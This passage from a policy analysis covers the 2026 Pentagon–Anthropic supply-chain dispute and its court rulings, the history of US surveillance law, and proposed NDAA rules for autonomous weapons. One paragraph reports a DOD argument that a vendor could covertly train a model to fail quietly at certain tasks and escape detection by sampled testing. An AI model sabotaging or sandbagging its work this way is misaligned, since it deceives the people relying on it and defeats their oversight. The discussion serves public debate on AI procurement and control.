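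In the California case, the government's lawyers eventually admitted that no statute authorized the ban on all commercial activity. They asked Judge Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he had no power to order it. She refused, partly because DOD had never withdrawn the post and had declined in March to agree to an order blocking it. She also reasoned that DOD could enforce the ban quietly by giving no new contracts to companies that disobeyed.

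The ban and the other measures against Anthropic harmed the company before any judge ruled. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, law firms advised clients to reconsider their ties with Anthropic, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. In May, the Congressional Research Service was less sure of the effect because the company's revenue was growing fast and its direct federal contracts were small.

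The ban probably belongs in Jackson's third category, because Congress had already decided how far an exclusion reaches. Trump's order to civilian agencies is harder to place, since a president has considerable say over what agencies buy. Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the order violated the separation of powers under *Youngstown*, but she still blocked agencies from carrying it out because it punished protected speech.

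### The California rulings

Lin issued her first injunction on March 26, after finding that Anthropic would probably prove retaliation, denial of a fair process and a violation of the 2010 statute. The injunction restored the conditions that existed before Trump's post. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

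In her final ruling of August 27, Lin first addressed the constitutional question. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken them anyway. The government argued that the contract terms alone made Anthropic a risk. But Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and the government's lawyers had also argued that the company might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. Lin took that argument as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting DOD's terms.

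On due process, she relied on earlier D.C. Circuit rulings. In a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, that court had recently held that DOD must normally give a firm notice before labeling it a Chinese military company. Anthropic is American and did substantial business with the government, and DOD had shown no emergency that justified skipping notice.

The statutory question was whether a company that openly insists on contract terms can be a "supply chain risk" under the 2010 law. Congress defined the term as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert acts. The Senate report on the law describes threats such as counterfeit parts and malicious code, which fits her reading. DOD's remaining argument was that a company this hostile might tamper with a future version of Claude.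 Lin answered that many technology vendors could in principle do the same, and that asking questions and bargaining stubbornly do not make a vendor an adversary.

DOD had also failed to follow required procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael wrote it while he was also the official negotiating with Anthropic. The government called this error and the omissions from Hegseth's letters to Congress harmless, but Lin ruled that the skipped steps were central to the statute. She added that the committees' failure to ask for more information does not show what they would have done if DOD had briefed them properly. Congress had required DOD to inform it, and the court enforced that requirement although no committee had asked it to.

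### The rulings in Washington

Anthropic's other case concerned the 2018 act, under which challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026) and sped up the schedule.

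The panel refused to block the designation because it judged that the harm of having judges manage how DOD obtained vital AI technology during a war outweighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It had not yet decided whether the designation was legal. The order ran to four pages, compared with 43 for Lin's injunction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

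At the hearing on May 19, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that if Hegseth distrusted future versions of Claude, he could decline to buy them. Katsas called Anthropic a "good corporate citizen" but was uneasy about a company deciding what a commercial product may do, according to Courthouse News. When he asked why Anthropic could not build its ban on lethal autonomous warfare into the model, Dunbar said this was not yet possible. By June 4, DOD had answered a request to reconsider its decision, and later that month the court joined Anthropic's second petition to the first.

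The panel upheld the designation on September 25. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Katsas reasoned that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

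That definition is the main legal difference between the two cases. The 2010 law refers to "an adversary", but the 2018 act refers to "any person", which can include an American company that means no harm. The 2018 act's list of harmful acts also ends with "otherwise manipulate", which is looser than the 2010 law's "otherwise subvert".

In its petition for a rehearing by the full court, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of "hostility or bad motive". It also objects that Hegseth skipped the notice the act requires. A company named as a risk normally has 30 days to respond before the decision, but the secretary can act at once and hear the company afterward if an urgent national security interest demands it. The panel accepted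 his use of this exception.

Kevin Frazier argues in the legal publication Lawfare that the panel relied too heavily on a dictionary and that Congress's own record points to a different kind of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The text also helps Anthropic somewhat. The 2018 list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. A restriction that a supplier announces and writes into a contract doesn't look much like sabotage. The wording is loose enough that the panel's reading is still possible, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, has warned that this reading widens the range of conduct that can count as a risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

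The rehearing petition was still pending in late November. In the meantime, a few words Congress had put in the 2018 act let DOD keep excluding Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. Contractors could use Claude for their other customers, and under Lin's ruling the civilian agencies that had dropped Claude could not enforce Trump's order.

### The case for broad discretion

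Anthropic had more supporters than the government in the D.C. Circuit. Those filing briefs for the company included the American Civil Liberties Union, former service secretaries, 149 former judges, several technology trade groups and Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks Congress should set the rules. The docket lists one brief for DOD, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

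Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. He is concerned about the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses, and his argument does not depend on Anthropic being malicious. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work in an unexpected case, and a supplier that has already ruled out some uses may rule out more.

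Michael's memorandum also argues that a vendor that disapproves of its customer could train the next version of its model to fail quietly at certain tasks. DOD might not detect the change, because AI models are black boxes and testing only samples their behavior. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, which weakens the argument considerably. A public quarrel might still be a reason to worry more about one vendor than another, but it is a poor signal, because a vendor that kept the same opinions private would pose the same risk unnoticed.

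DOD also argued that canceling its own contract would not remove Claude from contractors' products. This seems the strongest practical reason to use an exclusion law, since much of the military's access to Claude came through other companies. Lin found that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem and that ordinary procurement rules already offer some control over subcontractors. A better record might have persuaded her that those rules were too weak.

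Congress has reason to write security laws broadly, because it cannot list future threats and a secretary may need to act within hours. This justifies the emergency exception in the 2018 act, but using the exception against Anthropic is harder to defend. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help DOD move to another supplier, and the removal order gave DOD's offices up to 180 days to comply. During that period, DOD could have given Anthropic 30 days to respond.

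### The export order of June

The Commerce Department used a different power on June 12, when it barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, three days after Anthropic released them. According to Legis1, a political news service, congressional researchers reported in July that the restriction covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic presumably switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans.

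Export law suits this sort of action well. It treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, and the department can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the procedural rules and lawsuits that other agencies face, so a company would have to bring a constitutional claim or show that the department had acted entirely outside the act. This order ended after 18 days, which left little time for a court to rule on such a claim.

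On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government evaluation of advanced models that expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or approval before release. Ten days later, the export restriction took two products off the market, much as refusing a license would have done. The executive order's disclaimer had left the executive's statutory powers in place.

The June restriction governed who could use Anthropic's models, while the company's dispute with DOD was about how the military could use them. Timing alone does not show that the restriction was punishment for the dispute. But the power to take a company's newest product off the market within days, without telling Congress why, gives the executive an advantage in any negotiation with that company, whether or not anyone mentions that power.

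### Representative Liccardo's amendment

Within a week of the break, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, offered an amendment to the Defense Production Act. He did so at an early March meeting of the House Financial Services Committee, which handles that act. The amendment would have prohibited agencies from retaliating against vendors that limit the use of their high-risk technology "in ways to mitigate the risk to United States citizens", according to QOSHE's *Silicon Valley Democrat to target retaliation against tech vendors amid Anthropic fallout* (2026), a repost of an article from The Hill. Liccardo objected both to supply-chain labels and to orders forcing companies to supply products. He argued that DOD's promise to follow the law means little where Congress "has not meaningfully legislated".

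The committee defeated the amendment 25 to 16, along party lines. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* reports that supporters said Anthropic was asking for reasonable guardrails. Opponents said the amendment was premature and did not belong in the Defense Production Act. One argued that Congress had not "even figured out what to do on artificial intelligence" and should not force an answer into this bill.

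The objection that the amendment was in the wrong place had some merit. The Defense Production Act contains the power to compel supply, but the designation powers are in procurement laws that other committees handle. The objection about timing is weaker, because the amendment would only have kept the executive from punishing a company while the question of which military uses of AI are acceptable was open. It did not require Congress to answer that question.

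The larger difficulty is the word "retaliating". DOD must be able to stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, so a court applying a rule against retaliation has to work out whether an official was rejecting the terms or punishing the company. Lin could do so because Trump and Hegseth had expressed their anger publicly, but a more careful official would leave less evidence. The amendment would also have left agencies and courts to argue over which limits reduce a risk to citizens.

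Congress could avoid questions of motive by narrowing the powers. In the 2018 act, it could replace "any person" with "an adversary" and state that an openly disclosed contract term is not a supply-chain risk. It could make an emergency exclusion lapse after 30 days unless the secretary has heard from the company and sent the committees a substantive account of the alternatives. It could amend the Defense Production Act so that a priority order can change when a company delivers but not its established safety terms. It could also require the Commerce Department to promptly explain to the committees any export restriction on a product already on sale.

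The Defense Production Act is the easiest of these laws for Congress to change. Most of it expires unless Congress renews it, so either chamber can demand changes in exchange for its vote. The 2010 designation law also had an expiry date until Congress made it permanent in 2018. Narrowing it now requires a new law, which the president can veto.

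## Laws that set how telephone and internet companies assist surveillance

Surveillance law is much more detailed than the Defense Production Act and the exclusion laws, which give officials wide powers over suppliers and few instructions. Since 1978 Congress has spelled out what telephone and internet companies must do for the security agencies, what document a company can ask to see first, and who pays. Congress usually acted only after a leak or a newspaper story exposed an arrangement that officials and companies had made in private, and sometimes it then made the arrangement legal.

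### Telegrams for the NSA

Military censors read international telegrams during the Second World War. In August 1945 the Army asked the three main telegraph companies, RCA, ITT and Western Union, to keep supplying copies in peacetime. The companies feared this was illegal. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured them that the Truman administration would not prosecute, though he could not speak for later administrations. His successor repeated the promise in 1949, and the companies apparently did not ask for it again.

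After the NSA was created in 1952, it took over the operation, code-named SHAMROCK. By the 1970s its analysts were selecting about 150,000 telegrams a month to read. The NSA also searched its intercepts for Americans on watch lists, including civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. No statute authorized any of this, and no court knew about it.

DOD ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, after Senate investigators had begun asking questions. The Senate had created their committee that January, a month after The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on American dissidents. The committee's chairman, Idaho Democrat Frank Church, published its account of SHAMROCK that November over the Ford administration's objections.

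These revelations led Congress to pass FISA in 1978 (Goitein, 2026). The law gave companies grounds to refuse officials' informal requests for help. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must show a judge on a secret court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The judge's order specifies what the company must supply and requires the government to pay the prevailing rate. Nobody can sue a company for obeying the order. An official who wiretaps outside the law commits a crime. The attorney general must report the number of applications and orders each year.

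For more than twenty years the court approved almost every application. Critics called it a rubber stamp, and defenders said the Justice Department had learned not to bring weak cases. Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the applications were secret and only the government argued before the judges.

### The 1994 wiretap law

The next major law began with a request from the FBI rather than a scandal. By the early 1990s, phone companies were installing digital switches and selling mobile phones and call forwarding, and agents with valid wiretap orders sometimes could not intercept calls. The FBI asked Congress to require companies to build networks that agents could tap. Its first proposal, in 1992, covered even private computer networks and won little support.

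The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires phone carriers to be able to isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to agents who have a court order or other lawful authority. But the FBI may not dictate equipment design. Industry bodies write the technical standards, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) settles disputes. Congress exempted email and other "information services". A carrier does not have to decrypt a message unless it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. Congress also authorized $500 million to upgrade equipment that carriers installed before 1995.

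CALEA also requires "the affirmative intervention" of a carrier's employee before a wiretap on the carrier's premises can start. Congress gave phone companies this role so that agents could not listen at will, and it is close to the approval role in operations that DOD complained in 2026 Anthropic wanted. The employee checks for a valid order but has no say over whether the investigation is wise. That check would suit Anthropic's surveillance limit better than its weapons limit, because a wiretap can usually wait while an employee checks the order, and a battle cannot.

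The bargain has lasted three decades, though not smoothly. The FBI and the carriers fought over the standards, and the FCC pushed back the 1998 deadline for carriers to comply. In 2005 the FCC extended the duty to broadband and internet phone services, and a divided appeals court upheld the extension the next year. Critics had warned from the start that intruders could exploit wiretapping access built into the networks. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several phone companies and copied some information that the government had sought under court orders.

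### Immunity after the fact

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to bypass the FISA court. The agency intercepted calls and emails between the United States and other countries when it suspected a link to terrorism, and it collected phone and internet records in bulk. Several large companies helped, relying on letters stating that the president had authorized the program. All but one of the letters also stated that the attorney general considered it lawful. The exception, sent in 2004 after the Justice Department objected, cited the White House counsel's opinion instead.

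Qwest, a phone company in the western states, reportedly refused to give officials its customers' phone records. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said through his lawyer in 2006 that officials had asked for the records in the fall of 2001, and that he turned them down after learning that they had no court order or other legal process and did not want to seek one. A jury convicted Nacchio of insider trading in 2007. He claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest by withholding a contract, but the judge kept most of his classified evidence out of the trial, so nobody tested the claim in public.

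The New York Times exposed the wiretapping in December 2005. Customers filed about forty lawsuits against the companies, and the Bush administration asked Congress to end them. In July 2008 Congress passed a law requiring judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a court order, or on a written request indicating that the president had authorized the activity and officials had found it lawful. A federal judge dismissed the main cases in 2009.

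Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith in an emergency and could not defend themselves without revealing secrets. The second point is a real difficulty, because the government would not let them show a judge what they had done. But since 1978 the law had protected any company that obtained a court order or a proper certification from the attorney general, so retroactive immunity mattered only to companies that might have lacked one. Congress rewarded companies for cooperating without insisting on these documents and did nothing for any company that had required them. A lawyer advising an AI vendor today could reasonably conclude that it is safer to cooperate first and seek protection later.

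The 2008 law also put part of the program into statute as section 702 of FISA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify rules for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and searching the data collected. The FISA court reviews the rules and can approve them for up to a year. The government can then direct US companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target.

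A company can challenge a directive before the court, as Yahoo did under a temporary law that preceded section 702. The government asked for fines starting at $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost in 2008. For years, Yahoo could not tell its users about the challenge.

### Phone records in bulk

The bulk collection of phone records also had a legal basis, but a secret one. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the FISA court read this to cover the records of nearly all calls, because some of them might turn out to matter. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. By August 2013 no phone company had challenged an order, according to a judge on the court. The companies' right to object did little to protect their customers, who bore the harm of compliance without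 knowing about it.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders in June 2013. Seven months later the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog inside the executive branch, found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 had never authorized the program.

Congress let section 215 expire for a day and then passed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2, 2015. Under the new law, the phone companies kept the records. The NSA needed a court order based on a specific term, such as a phone number, and could then get the records of that number's contacts and of their contacts. Companies received payment and immunity. The court could appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government, and the government had to publish important rulings, at least in summary.

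The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, appears to have complied with the ban on bulk collection. But the new yearly counts showed that narrower orders could still bring in a large number of records. In 2017 the agency received about 534 million call records, many of them duplicates, while pursuing 40 targets. In 2018 it said some companies had sent records it had no right to receive, and it deleted everything it had gathered under the 2015 system. It shut the system down early the next year. The oversight board later reported that the system had cost about $100 million and had twice produced information that the FBI did not already have.

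The authority lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal. The program, which officials had once called vital, ended partly because the law required them to publish statistics about it.

### Apple's locked phone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone but could not unlock it, because the phone might erase itself after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their work. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger every iPhone and that no law required Apple to build it.

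The same month, a judge in Brooklyn sided with Apple in a drug case. He reasoned that Congress had written detailed rules in CALEA and had considered extending them to companies like Apple but had not done so, and that an old general statute could not fill that gap. Ten years later, Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic raised much the same question.

In April 2016, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, published a draft bill that would have required any company that received a court order to supply readable data or help the government get it. Security experts said the bill would outlaw strong encryption, the White House did not endorse it, and the senators never introduced it. By then the FBI had dropped the San Bernardino case, because an outside firm had found a way into the phone.

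The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that one of the FBI's vendors had been close to a way to unlock the iPhone before the government went to court. Once the FBI had the data, lawmakers had less reason to settle the question, and no appeals court ruled on it. DOD likewise made its dispute much less urgent in 2026 by finding other AI models.

### What an AI law could borrow

The surveillance statutes share several working parts that DOD's AI agreements mostly lack.

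| Part | In surveillance law | In DOD's 2026 AI deals |
|---|---|---|
| Defined duty | CALEA lists what a carrier's network must be able to do | The vendor supplies a model for almost any lawful purpose |
| Order the company can ask to see | A FISA order or written directive | None for a particular use |
| Way to object | A challenge before the FISA court | A complaint, withdrawal or a contract lawsuit |
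| Immunity | Protection for obeying a valid order | No statute specific to AI models |
| Cost recovery | The government pays for the help | The government pays the contract price |
| Court that sees secret facts | The FISA court reviews procedures and compliance | No court routinely reviews how DOD uses a model |
| Public counts | Yearly totals of orders, targets and some searches | No public totals of use |

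The court order is the part of these laws that matters most to a company, because the company can ask for a document instead of arguing about ethics. If Congress had required a court order before DOD could use AI to profile Americans, Anthropic could have asked to see one, and neither side would have needed to trust the other's interpretation of "lawful".

A phone company can withhold its customers' records until it receives an order, but DOD already has the data it wants Claude to analyze, so the AI vendor can withhold only the analysis. Surveillance law regulates how agencies collect information much more than how they use it afterward. Congress has debated those later uses for years in connection with section 702.

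### Section 702 expires

When the government targets a foreigner under section 702, it also collects the messages that Americans send to that person. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI and other agencies can search this material for an American's communications without a warrant. In 2024 a House amendment to require a warrant for these searches failed on a 212–212 tie. Congress then renewed the law for two years and widened the range of businesses that the government can compel to help with surveillance.

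Reformers saw the new expiry date, April 20, 2026, as their chance to change the law. After a ten-day extension, the House voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal. ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) reports that the bill added criminal penalties and required the FBI to write statements about searches for Americans' information. House leaders also attached a permanent ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency, which the Senate majority leader had warned would make the bill "dead on arrival" (Schmad, 2026). Congress then extended the law again, to June 12.

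Trump next chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to extend the program under him. On June 11 the House failed to pass another short extension. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) predicted that day that the law would lapse, and it did, for the first time since 2008.

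Collection continued after the statute expired because the FISA court had approved a new one-year certification in March and Congress had provided that existing authorizations would outlast the statute. The Congressional Research Service explains that companies must still obey directives or risk contempt, and that they keep their immunity. The Brennan Center calculates that the certification lasts until March 17, 2027. An expiry date gives Congress less leverage when collection can continue past it.

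On June 6, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, had already urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, "if necessary", to fill the gap. If the president ordered the surveillance on his own authority after March, he would be acting, as Bush did in 2001, against a statute that makes unauthorized electronic surveillance a crime.

The case for renewing section 702 is substantial. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence brief relies on it, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has said that losing it would endanger troops. The FBI has long argued that many of its searches are meant to find American victims of hackers or foreign spies, and that it would seldom have the evidence for a warrant. Reformers answer that agents have also searched for information about protesters, campaign donors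 and a state judge who had complained about police abuses.

### AI enters the surveillance debate

The Anthropic dispute brought AI into this argument in 2026. In March, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wrote to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI about what their contracts let governments do, according to his office's announcement, *Wyden Questions Major AI Companies About Federal Contracts After Pentagon Bans Anthropic*. In *FISA*, an April 16 speech to the Senate, Wyden (2026) read out Amodei's warning about purchased data. He also said that none of the companies he had asked about bulk surveillance data had denied that agencies could use its products to analyze such data.

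Also in March, Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* proposed questions for members of Congress to ask before renewing section 702. One was whether the FISA court had received a full description of the AI systems used in the program, since the court can only supervise what officials tell it about.

*AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) explains how language models can weaken the rules on searching for Americans. Those rules now apply when an analyst types a name, email address or other identifier, which the system logs. A model can respond to the meaning of a question instead. If an analyst asked who was organizing a protest, the model could find a person whose name nobody had typed and whose messages never used the word "protest".

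Language models could also weaken other privacy safeguards. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label, and an analyst must file a request to see the name. A model that compares several reports may work out the name without a request or a record. Agencies must also delete unreviewed material after about five years, but analysts might keep more of it if they think a model could someday find a connection. In an article, Faiza Patel asks Congress to make agencies prove that these rules still work when they use language models. This is a good test because Congress would not have to guess which models agencies will buy.

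Her argument also casts doubt on the public counts of FBI searches for Americans. If agents start asking a model questions without naming anyone, the published total could fall while they learn more about more Americans. There were 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The government's report says the number "slightly increased" in 2025, while Wyden told the Senate that it had grown by more than a third. He added that searches involving sensitive people, such as journalists and elected officials, had more than tripled and that the FBI would not say why.

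Secrecy also limits the rest of the debate. In its March 17 ruling, the FISA court found major compliance problems, according to Wyden, and the press reported that the administration was appealing. Cotton and the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, asked officials to release the ruling within 15 days. By early December the government still had not published it, so most members of Congress were voting on renewal without a public version of the court's findings.

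### Bills on purchased data

Section 702 does not cover data that agencies buy, the gap Amodei described. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required intelligence and law enforcement agencies to get a warrant before buying personal information from brokers. The Biden White House opposed it (IAPP, *US House passes bill limiting sale of personal data to intelligence agencies*, 2024), and the Senate never voted on it.

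The fight over section 702 revived the idea. Wyden's group introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would renew section 702 for four years and require a warrant, with emergency exceptions, to access Americans' communications collected under it. *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), from Rep. Lofgren's office, says the bill would also ban buying Americans' data without a warrant and require federal law enforcement to get one for location, browsing, search and chatbot records. The chatbot clause treats AI companies like phone companies, as holders of records that the government might want. In April Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, offered the purchase ban as an amendment to the renewal bill.

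In May, the House Appropriations Committee adopted similar language from Adriano Espaillat, a New York Democrat, in a funding bill, according to Demand Progress' *House Committee Advances Privacy Protections Against Data Brokers* (2026), though a committee vote is only an early step toward passing a law.

The FBI's director confirmed in early 2026 that the bureau was buying Americans' location data. The Brennan Center (2026) points out that a working group set up by the intelligence director's office had warned that no one in the intelligence community knew exactly what the agencies had purchased or how they used it. Auditors could check compliance with a purchase ban by looking for invoices, but the ban would not cover information the government gathers itself. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told the California court that AI could combine millions of public camera feeds to track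 a whole population in real time, which the government could do without buying anything from a broker.

The bills' prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) attributes to Senator Mike Rounds a plan to attach a renewal of section 702 to the NDAA before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before January because he expects "a very different 702" afterward. On November 12, more than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the renewal in conference without a proper debate. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Wyden says he has never felt so close to real reform. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the NDAA would include section 702. If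 they leave it out, the new Congress will have about ten weeks to act before the court's certification runs out.

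## The rules for military AI proposed in Congress in 2026

The annual defense bill (NDAA) that might carry the section 702 renewal also contains a long set of rules on military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its fiscal 2027 version on June 10, a little over three months after the break with Anthropic. Five days later its chair, Roger Wicker, sent it to the full Senate as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee wrote much less about military AI, and several Democrats introduced bills of their own. In mid-November the two chambers were still negotiating a common text.

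### What the Senate bill requires of autonomous weapons

Section 1647 would add a new section to title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. It would first direct DOD to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", provided that people keep appropriate oversight. Liang reads the committee's text as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons while regulating them. Anthropic's red line ruled out such weapons, but the Senate bill would let DOD field a weapon that chooses and attacks its own targets once it had passed the required reviews and tests.

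The bill defines an autonomous weapon system much as Directive 3000.09 does, and includes weapons whose operators can step in but do not have to.

The bill requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It defines this as the ability to understand the setting in which the weapon operates, to supervise and stop it, and to ensure that it complies with the law. The requirement to be able to supervise and stop the weapon applies only "when appropriate given system design", so designers have a large say in how much control a commander gets.

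DOD has used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012 without clearly defining it. The Senate bill defines it in terms of risk. A weapon is Level 1 if a failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. These levels determine how thoroughly DOD must test a weapon, but they don't specify whether a person must approve each strike, each mission, or only the decision to field the weapon.

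The bill also lists six features that DOD must ensure "to the maximum extent practicable". Half of them carry a further qualification:

| Feature | Further qualification |
|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the weapon during a mission | "when appropriate given system design" |
| Commanders or operators can stop its use of force at any stage | "when appropriate given system design" |
| Operators can take manual control if an enemy jams, deceives or attacks the system | "when appropriate given system design" |
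| Operators get enough information to understand and control what it does | None |
| The system records how it selected targets and what its operators did, so that others can review a strike | None |
| It operates within US and international law, the rules of engagement and DOD policy | None |

This list includes obeying the law, so read literally, it could mean that DOD must obey the law only as far as practicable. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant that, and the law of war binds the military anyway.

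Another, stricter passage requires personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, and requires operators to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended or illegal ways. Neither duty carries the qualifications in the table. DOD's lawyers would have to reconcile a duty to monitor every such weapon with permission to design some that nobody supervises.

The Senate bill would require DOD to review each system before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding it. The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else the secretary picks, would conduct the reviews in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, has been that under secretary. The bill would give one official more power than the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, which requires the approval of two under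 secretaries and the vice chairman at each stage.

The reviewer must confirm, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that DOD lawyers have examined it. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If its design does not ensure this, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. An approval lasts three years and covers any "substantially similar variant". The bill does not define that phrase, which matters because a small software update can change how an AI model behaves.

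The bill would make DOD's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, responsible for testing. The office would have to test systems against enemies who adapt, look for unexpected behavior, and check that developers can reprogram a system quickly when something goes wrong. Level 2 systems would have to meet all twelve of the bill's testing requirements, and Level 1 systems only the relevant ones. Liang points out that the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

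The bill would also create a central record of failures and near misses, modeled on aviation safety reporting. Units would have to report any case in which a system selected a target against its commander's intent, even if no attack followed. DOD would report to the defense committees on the whole section every year until 2037.

Section 1653 is broader, covering all weapons without exceptions. It gives DOD 180 days to issue regulations that keep force under "a clear, accountable, and identifiable human chain of command and control". After any use of force involving an AI system, reviewers must be able to identify the people responsible. Exercises must also test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. But the section requires AI weapons to follow Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so DOD could change that part of the standard by rewriting the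 directive.

Another provision, Section 1652, would bar DOD from buying products that use AI unless the contractor first supplies a detailed list of what is in them, including safety settings and filters. DOD would then learn about a vendor's technical limits before signing a contract rather than during an operation. The provision does not settle whether vendors may set such limits.

### Exceptions and the wartime clause

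Section 1647 applies only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI used in "lethal targeting engagements" to validate a target, decide whether to attack, acquire the target or set the terms of the strike. Validating a target means checking that it meets the legal criteria for an attack.

The list does not clearly include the earlier step in which AI searches intelligence data and suggests targets. US Central Command reportedly used Anthropic's models to identify targets in Iran. The section might also not cover the false report about a Chinese ship that the military nearly acted on during the same war, because the AI had helped produce an intelligence report.

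The bill exempts ten categories of systems from its rules on human judgment, review and testing. These include unguided munitions, unarmed platforms, and supervised defenses that shoot down incoming missiles. The bill also exempts mines and cyber tools that DOD reasonably considers non-lethal. A homing weapon is exempt if a person has chosen its individual target by the time of launch and the weapon does not have to tell possible targets apart.

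The bill's definitions are more lenient toward homing weapons. A weapon does not count as autonomous merely because it steers itself at the end of its flight toward a "target class" that a person has chosen, such as tanks or perhaps military trucks. A drone that flies to an area, finds something resembling a tank and hits it would not qualify for the exception, because nobody chose that particular tank, but it might still escape review under the definition. House and Senate negotiators could close this gap by using the individual-target wording in both the exception and the definition.

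Unlike Directive 3000.09, the Senate bill has no waiver procedure. It states that nothing in the section prevents the lawful use of military capabilities, or the rapid development and deployment of AI in a national security crisis, conflict or war. This clause doesn't require anyone to declare a crisis, sign anything or tell Congress. The fiscal 2026 NDAA requires notice to the committees when DOD waives the directive, but DOD could argue that relying on the clause is not a waiver. The Iran war would have triggered the clause at a time when troops were using AI on a large scale and its reliability mattered most.

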